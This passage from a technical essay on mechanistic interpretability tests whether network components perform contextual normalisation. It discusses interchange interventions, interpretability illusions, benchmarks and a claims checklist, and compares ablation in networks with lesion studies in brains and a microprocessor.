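Transplanting the pool from one context into another should make the response follow the transplanted value. The theory of causal abstraction turns this idea into a test of a complete hypothesis. The experimenter writes the hypothesis as a small program with named variables and assigns each variable to a part of the network. The experimenter then runs both on one input, but gives a chosen variable and its matching part of the network the values they take on another input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these transplants for which the two outputs agree. If the output is continuous, the experimenter can instead measure how closely the program's output matches the network's.

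Two programs can both compute a pool P = c, with one outputting x / (1 + P) and the other outputting 0.625x − 0.5P.

| Condition | Output of the dividing program | Output of the subtracting program |
|---|---|---|
| x = 4, c = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x = 4, c = 3 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 4, either context, P set to its mean of 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| x = 8, c = 1, P taken from c = 3 | 2 | 3.5 |

The two programs give the same outputs for the first two inputs, and setting P to its mean removes the context effect from both. An experimenter who checked only whether the effect disappeared could not tell division from subtraction. The transplant in the last row distinguishes them, and it also links the division to the component that received the new value.

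Geiger and colleagues treat ablation as a special case with a much simpler program, which contains only an input, an output and a switch. The program gives the network's normal output when the switch is off and the expected deficit when it is on. Because the program has no variable for the context, a successful ablation can show that the network uses information about the context, but not how.

### Objections to transplant tests

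A transplant along a single direction can succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes directions that combine two others. The activation along the first differs between the inputs but has no effect on later parts of the network. The activation along the second is the same for both inputs, but changing it could change the output.

Suppose a component's activation is (2, 0) in context 1 and (0, 0) in context 2. The output depends only on the second number, so this component contributes nothing to the context effect. The experimenter then transplants the component's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from context 1 into context 2. That value is 1.41 in context 1 and 0 in context 2, so the transplant adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1) to the activation. The second number becomes 1, which never happens in normal operation, and the output changes.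 The transplant has activated a hidden pathway, and other interventions can also activate pathways of this kind.

The paper reports such a direction in a feedforward block of a language model that had to choose between two names. Transplanting activity along this direction appeared to change the model's information about the order of the names, although the block hardly contributes to the task. The paper predicts that many feedforward blocks contain such directions, because a block's output weights ignore much of the activity in its hidden layer. It describes directions in the residual stream as less prone to the problem.

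Two quick checks would expose the false result in the example. Transplanting the whole component gives (2, 0), which leaves the output unchanged. The experimenter can also remove the part of the direction that later weights map to zero. Only the second number then remains, and it is the same in both contexts, so the transplant has no effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute the diagnosis. They show that some intuitive and desirable explanations also fit Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion, so a search for illusions could reject good explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated the directions. If they are right, failing such a check does not refute a hypothesis. The two-number example still shows that a successful transplant along a fitted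 direction is not enough to confirm a hypothesis.

A broader objection is that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network can be matched to every algorithm if the map linking a program's variables to a network's activations can be any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. One of their assumptions is that different inputs lead to different hidden activations.

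They also tested language models whose weights were still random. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy on the two-name task reached 100 per cent, although these models could not do the task. As the models trained, simpler maps were enough to reach 100 per cent. A high score is therefore informative only when the map is simple, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how simple it has to be. A practical control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the interventions succeed there too, their success in the trained network is not evidence for the hypothesis.

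Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the trivial result but could miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable this way, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do.

The divisor of a normalisation layer needs separate treatment because it depends on the length of a vector, which no single direction captures. The architecture specifies the formula for the divisor, so the experimenter can calculate it and swap it between contexts without fitting a map. Sutter and colleagues' objection therefore does not apply to this swap.

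### Networks with a known answer

The most demanding check tests the method on a network whose mechanism the experimenter already knows. This guards against a search procedure that could find something plausible in any network. The hand-built ten-neuron network and the pathways that Liu and Chen planted in language models served this purpose.

Most comparisons of interpretability methods use shared tasks. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has four tasks, five models and two tracks. The first track tests methods for finding the components and connections that matter for a task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the score, which is the area under a curve showing how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. The second track tests methods for finding a variable inside an activation vector, and scores them on whether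 changing that variable changes the output as expected.

In *MIB*'s original results, attribution methods and methods that optimise a mask over the components did best in the first track. In the second track, a method that fits directions using a stated hypothesis did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons. That is a reason to look for a pool among single neurons before training an autoencoder to find one.

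Entries to the 2025 shared task improved results on the first track by combining several methods and discarding components whose contributions were unstable. On the second track, non-linear methods improved results substantially. Given Sutter and colleagues' result, some of this improvement may come from the flexibility of the maps. A comparison with untrained networks could test this.

These benchmarks provide little evidence about how well a method finds normalisers. *MIB*'s tasks include choosing between two names and answering questions about colours and science, none of which isolates the rescaling of a response by its context. No published test set seems to contain a planted mechanism for contextual normalisation.

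An experimenter can build a small one from the toy network by setting the weights by hand and including parts that a faulty method might mistake for the pool. The following results are the correct ones for x = 4 and contexts of 1 and 3:

| Planted part | Does its value reveal the context? | I when set to its mean | I when swapped between contexts | Response at c = 1 with its value from x = 8, c = 1 |
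|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Yes | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Gain | No | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unused copy of the context | Yes | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Output | Yes | 0.69 | 1.39 | 4 |

A probe would select three of the four parts, and the first two ablations would select the pool and the output. Only ablation combined with a transplant between targets identifies the pool alone.

The same parts can be planted in a larger trained network. For example, the experimenter can rewire a little-used neuron so that its activity follows the context and it writes in a direction that the output matrix maps to zero. Someone who does not know which neuron was changed should then run the full search. Success would show that the procedure can find this kind of mechanism, but a learned mechanism may be spread over more components and be harder to find.

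### A checklist for claiming that component X normalises

Meeting the first three conditions supports the claim that removing X changes the context effect, but claiming that X performs the normalisation requires meeting all the conditions.

1. Tests confirm that the code removes X and nothing else, and the report of the experiment states which normalisation layers recomputed their divisors.
2. The responses have room to rise and fall in every context, and removing X changes their log ratio on targets that played no part in selecting X.
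3. The signed value of I for X exceeds that of controls matched for number, type, layer and output size.
4. Removing X spares the response to the target alone, while removing some other component lowers that response and spares the context effect.
5. Swapping X's value between contexts makes the response follow the new value. Swapping it between targets in the same context leaves the response unchanged, unless the target enters the pool.
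6. Restoring X alone brings back most of the context effect.
7. If X is a fitted direction, transplanting the whole component also works, and the same fitting procedure fails on an untrained network.
8. The complete procedure finds a planted pool and rejects the planted gain, copy and output.

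## Where lesion reasoning from brains fails in networks

According to lesion reasoning, if removing a part abolishes an ability, the part contributes to that ability. Neuroscientists developed this reasoning for brains, where it is already hard to apply. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) warn in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* that causal experiments are difficult to interpret when a function is distributed over a large network. Artificial networks remove some of the difficulties and add others, because lesion reasoning depends on several facts about brains that are not true of artificial networks.

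### Reversibility

Temporary silencing limits an animal's recovery and lets the animal serve as its own control. Experimenters can alternate normal and silenced sessions. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* explains that this alternation controls for habits and biases that differ between individuals or drift over time.

Every ablation in a network is exactly reversible, because the experimenter can reload the original weights. Deleting a neuron permanently also produces the same output as switching it off for one forward pass. Permanent and temporary lesions therefore differ only if the experimenter trains the damaged network further, as Meyes and colleagues did with VGG-19.

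If performance recovers during that training, the cause is ambiguous, as it is when an animal recovers after a permanent lesion. According to *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, either the lost area was never directly involved or another area took over its function.

The review *Reversible deactivation of cerebral network components* (1996) drew four conclusions from temporary silencing in animals:

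- What a part of the brain does depends on what other parts are doing at the time.
- A single part contributes to several behaviours.
- The brain's plasticity tends to reduce the deficits that a lesion causes.
- Feedforward and lateral connections contribute in different ways.

The first two also hold in many trained networks, and the fourth can hold in recurrent ones. The third does not hold in a network with fixed weights, because it cannot learn to work around the damage. The review also predicted that studying feedback would bring the greatest near-term gains, and Nassi and colleagues later studied it by cooling V2 and V3.

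### Compensation over time

An animal can compensate for inactivated brain tissue before the tissue recovers. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys. LIP neurons accumulate evidence for decisions that the animal reports with an eye movement. Two of the monkeys judged whether moving dots drifted left or right, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Three of the four monkeys received muscimol, and the fourth received a gene for an inhibitory receptor that the experimenters then activated with a drug.

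In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right on about 60 per cent of trials when the correct target was on that side and 80 to 100 per cent when it was on the other. By trial 500 the bias had nearly gone, although recordings showed that the tissue was still silent. In the three monkeys given muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from one session to the next.

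At the end of the sessions, two of the monkeys still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side in a simple choice test, so the compensation was specific to the practised task. Its mechanism is unknown. The evidence for a decline within sessions was borderline in one monkey (p = 0.06).

Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a null result does not rule out a causal role for the silenced tissue. Two earlier studies had found little or no effect of silencing LIP. Jeurissen and colleagues silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue and followed the effect trial by trial. They suspect that the earlier studies left many relevant neurons active. Differences between the tasks may also have contributed to the differing results.

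A network with fixed weights cannot compensate in this way. It responds to the 500th input as it would if that input had come first, so the effect of an ablation does not fade and an experimenter can average it over all the inputs. This assumes that nothing carries over between inputs. A recurrent network may keep its internal state, and a language model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so an early error can affect later ones. Resetting the state and measuring single forward passes avoids both problems.

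Brains also compensate much faster. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment that labelled the 6 per cent of cells in one part of the hippocampus that had been active in a place where animals received cocaine. Silencing these cells activated other, previously quiet cells in real time. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* reports that when muscimol silenced the primary motor cortex in monkeys, premotor activity changed in both hemispheres as soon as the movement deficits began. These changes are the closest biological counterpart to self-repair within a forward pass.

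| When the compensation appears | Example in a brain | Counterpart in a network with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Quiet hippocampal cells become active | Self-repair by later components |
| Over hundreds of trials | The bias after silencing LIP fades | None, if the inputs are independent |
| Over hours or days | Birdsong recovers after a lesion (described below) | None without changing the network |

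Self-repair is also easier to trace than rapid compensation in a brain. Feedback connections let a change in one brain area reach almost any other, but in a single forward pass through a transformer, an ablation can only affect later components. If an earlier component starts to matter after the ablation, it must already have been producing the same output in the intact network. An experimenter can therefore search only downstream of the ablation for components that respond to it.

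### Activity levels after a lesion

Silencing one brain area can disable a second area that does not need the information the first one sends. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed this with two learned skills. In one, rats pressed a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. In earlier work, rats that had lost their motor cortex could still do this 5 to 10 days after the operation. But when the researchers silenced part of the motor cortex with muscimol, performance collapsed in all five rats tested. They later removed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterwards the skill was intact without any practice in between.

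The second skill was the courtship song of zebra finches. A small region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which controls the timing of the song. Muscimol in Nif reduced the song to something like the babbling of a young bird. After permanent lesions of Nif, the birds did not sing for the first day, but their songs were close to normal when they resumed.

To find out why, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. They analysed the four of eleven birds in which they had destroyed more than 80 per cent of Nif on that side. HVC activity dropped immediately, and the first songs were often degraded. HVC's resting activity returned over several hours, and the songs had recovered by the second day. Evidently HVC had relied on Nif for the excitation it needed to function, but not for information about the song.

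Otchy and colleagues reproduced this recovery in a model of HVC as a chain of neurons. Without Nif's input, many neurons failed to reach their firing threshold, so activity often stopped partway along the chain. The chain worked again after each neuron gradually adjusted its threshold to restore its usual activity. They acknowledge that other mechanisms might explain the recovery in the birds.

A circuit is called permissive if a behaviour needs its activity but not its information, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour cannot get elsewhere. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, was not surprised that temporary and permanent manipulations gave different results (Reardon, 2015, *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*). In his view, any one manipulation may reveal only part of how a dynamic system works.

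A standard network has no mechanism like HVC's for restoring its usual activity, so an ablated network stays in the state the birds were in just after the lesion, and a permissive component can look instructive indefinitely. A normalisation layer restores the length of an activation vector within the same pass but not its direction, so later layers may still receive patterns that did not occur in training.

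Suppose a later unit receives the toy network's response R and a second input p that is always 2, and outputs

max(0, R + p − 2)

The intact outputs are 2 at c = 1 and 1 at c = 3. Setting p to zero makes both outputs zero, which removes the difference between the contexts even though p carries no information about them. Replacing p with its mean changes nothing, which shows that p is permissive. The massive activations described earlier follow the same pattern.

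An experimenter can also imitate the birds' recovery by giving each later unit a new fixed threshold after the ablation. The new threshold restores the unit's average activity over all the inputs, with no training on the task. In this example the threshold falls from 2 to 0 and the outputs return to 2 and 1. If the experimenter instead removes the pool P, the response is 4 in both contexts, so no fixed threshold can make the two outputs differ. Adjusting the threshold can restore the context effect only if information about the context still reaches the unit by another route. Nobody seems to have used this adjustment to look for normalisers.

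The position of a lesion also determines how much of the usual activity survives. *Left/Right Brain, human motor control and the implications for robotics* (2024) describes a network with two halves modelled on the brain's hemispheres. When the input to one half was cut, its weights and biases still passed on a "default signal". Cutting that half's connection to the output layer removed its contribution to the output. The lesions removed so much that the outputs became less meaningful, which limits what the lesions can show about either half.

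Recovery in the brain can also conceal the role of inhibition, which matters here because inhibitory cells may supply the normalisation pool. *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits* summarises a study in which researchers silenced HVC's inhibitory neurons over a long period. The song deteriorated and then recovered, while HVC's activity and synapses changed. A test done only after recovery would have suggested that the song did not depend on those neurons.

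### Location

Neighbouring neurons in the cortex often have related functions, so silencing a small patch can remove a meaningful unit. It can also damage whatever happens to lie nearby or pass through. Bell and Bultitude (2017), in *Methods matter*, review two cases in which this misled researchers for years:

- Monkeys could no longer recognise objects after surgeons had removed the amygdala and hippocampus by suction. The operation also damaged the adjacent rhinal cortex. A toxin that killed neurons in the two structures but spared this cortex and the passing fibres caused no deficit.
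- Monkeys struggled to relearn which object brought a reward after surgeons had removed the orbitofrontal cortex by suction. Killing the neurons with a toxin, which leaves passing fibres intact, did not cause this problem. Removing only a small strip, placed so as to cut the fibres, did.

Both problems stem from the physical layout of the brain. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* explains that silencing too little tissue can leave enough to support the behaviour, while silencing too much can affect neighbouring areas. In their V1 recordings, Andrei and colleagues also found effects on tissue that the light was not meant to reach.

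The order of the neurons in an ordinary network layer has no meaning. Two neurons with the same activation function f, incoming weights of 2 and 3, and outgoing weights of 5 and 7 contribute 5f(2x) + 7f(3x). Swapping the neurons along with their weights doesn't change this sum. A block of adjacent neurons is therefore no more likely to share a function than a random selection from the layer. Bech and colleagues searched the cortex by moving a beam of light across a grid of sites, and that method can't be copied directly in such a layer. A neuron's neighbours are also no better as a control group than other neurons in the layer.

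Some positions in a network have meaning. Layers have a fixed order, the numbers in an attention head's output belong together, and a convolutional layer arranges its activations by their place in the input. Channel order is usually arbitrary, but it matters in GroupNorm, which groups channels by their order, so moving a channel from one group to another changes which channels are normalised together in both groups.

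The residual stream is a transformer's counterpart to passing fibres. Replacing the whole stream after block 6 also removes what blocks 1 to 5 added for later layers to use. Replacing only block 6's output avoids this. Even a precisely bounded ablation may not target a meaningful unit, since a function may lie along directions that span several neurons.

### Individuals

Animals differ from one another, and the same animal changes from day to day. A network has no fatigue, mood or memory of earlier tests, so comparing its intact and ablated copies is better controlled than comparing any two sessions with one monkey.

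One training run is a sample of one for a claim about an architecture, because another run starts with different weights and may distribute the normalisation differently.

Replication is also harder in networks in one respect. Bell and Bultitude note that surgeons can find cortical areas in macaques by visible landmarks, though the functional borders vary between animals. In two separately trained networks, the neurons labelled 400 in layer 3 have only that label in common. To replicate an ablation, the experimenter therefore has to repeat the whole search in the new network and check whether the components it finds do the same thing, rather than ablate the neuron with the same number.

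Before silencing LIP in each monkey, Jeurissen and colleagues similarly mapped the neurons that stayed active while the animal remembered where to look, then aimed the injections at that region. Ablating part of a network requires the same kind of functional mapping, but without anatomical landmarks to guide it.

### Lesioning every transistor in a microprocessor

The limits of lesion reasoning are easiest to see in a system that engineers fully understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor of several early home computers and games consoles. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

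Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped either one game or two. By lesion reasoning, a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is specific to that game.

Jonas and Kording call this finding grossly misleading, because the transistors implement simple functions such as adding binary digits. One game happens to need a particular operation during startup that another doesn't. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* makes the same point, noting that the chip's design reserves no transistors for particular programs. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the point to AI systems.

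Fakhar and Hilgetag criticise removing one element at a time. They argue that a local lesion can change activity throughout a network, and that even lesioning every element in turn does not remove this confound. Removing transistors in combination would reveal those that back each other up. But the test would still measure only whether a game starts, so it would not show that a transistor belongs to an adder.

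Another objection is that a brain is not a processor. The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) traces the comparison to large brain projects, which it describes as based on the premise that the brain operates like a supercomputer. Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from processors in many ways, including being noisier and more redundant, and advise caution in generalising. But they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on a brain.

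A large trained network, like a brain, often keeps working after losing a single neuron, whereas 44% of the chip's transistors were individually indispensable for every game. But a language model, like the chip, performs many tasks with the same parts, and the prompt determines which task it performs. An attention head that matters for one set of prompts may carry out a general operation that those prompts happen to require.

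As a remedy, Jonas and Kording suggest making the system perform a single operation repeatedly and then lesioning it. Matched inputs come close to this. If only the context changes and the measured outcome is the interaction I, the experimenter is testing for one operation rather than everything a task needs. Repeating the test with another kind of target and another kind of context would help show whether a component normalises in general or only for the original stimuli.

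### What a double dissociation proves

In the microprocessor, removing one transistor can stop Donkey Kong but leave Space Invaders running, and removing another can do the reverse. This is a double dissociation, even though both games run on the same hardware.

The toy network can produce one too. Task 1 requires a response above 1.5 at c = 1, and task 2 requires a response below 1.5 at c = 3. Both tasks use the same drive, gain and pool.

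| Intervention | R at c = 1 | R at c = 3 | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | Correct | Correct |
| Gain halved | 1 | 0.5 | Wrong | Correct |
| Pool set to 0 | 4 | 4 | Correct | Wrong |
| Pool set to 3 | 1 | 1 | Wrong | Correct |

Halving the gain and removing the pool produce a double dissociation between the tasks. This shows that the gain and the pool do different jobs, not that each task has its own mechanism. The last two rows are more troubling because they show a double dissociation from ablating the same component with two different replacement values. Experimenters should therefore use the same replacement rule for both ablations in a double dissociation, and report the responses as well as the scores.

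Brain researchers also have difficulty using lesions to locate functions. *From Action to Cognition* argues that lesion studies have mainly succeeded in separating the functional parts of cognition, not in identifying specialised brain areas. On this view, a double dissociation is evidence that two abilities differ in at least one process they require, though they may share most of the others.

For contextual normalisation, dissociating the context effect from the response to the target alone, as recommended earlier, is more informative than dissociating two complete tasks, because the outcomes of the first dissociation correspond to the functions of the pool and the gain.

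### What carries over and what only networks allow

Many of neuroscience's experimental methods work well in networks. Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol just above Nif, closer to HVC, and the song did not change, which is evidence against leakage into HVC as the explanation. Ablating matched components serves a similar purpose in a network. Jeurissen and colleagues varied the dose in the monkey with the added receptor and found a larger bias at higher doses. The experimenter can do the same in a network by multiplying a component's output by a factor between 1 and 0. Scaling the toy network's pool by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 gives context effects of 0.69, 0.51, 0.34 and 0, while scaling the gain to any value above zero leaves the effect at 0.69. A gradual decline is more convincing than a sudden collapse, because a collapse may mean that the activity has crossed a threshold somewhere else.

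Neuroscience also offers a way to state what kind of claim an experiment supports. For this, He and colleagues recommend the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. An ablation locates parts, but the claim that a component supplies a divisor is about the procedure, so it also needs evidence of how the response changes when the component takes particular values.

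Networks allow some tests that neuroscientists can only approximate. Bell and Bultitude describe how researchers test whether brain areas A and B work together. The researchers damage A in one hemisphere and B in the other, which usually has little effect because each hemisphere still has one intact area. They then cut the connections between the hemispheres. If an ability disappears only after this cut, it depends on communication between A and B. In a network, the experimenter can cut the connection from A to B directly.

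This kind of control would have helped in research on eye movements. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. Monkeys recover after permanent damage to either one but not to both, which suggested two independent pathways. Hanes and Wurtz (2001) then temporarily silenced the colliculus and stimulated the frontal eye field. According to Bell and Bultitude, the stimulation produced eye movements in only about half of the cases, and those were abnormally variable. The frontal eye field may need time to reorganise before it can work alone, or suddenly silencing the colliculus may have disturbed the circuits that both structures use. In a network, an experimenter could remove one pathway, hold the shared later stage at its usual average level, and see whether the other pathway works immediately.
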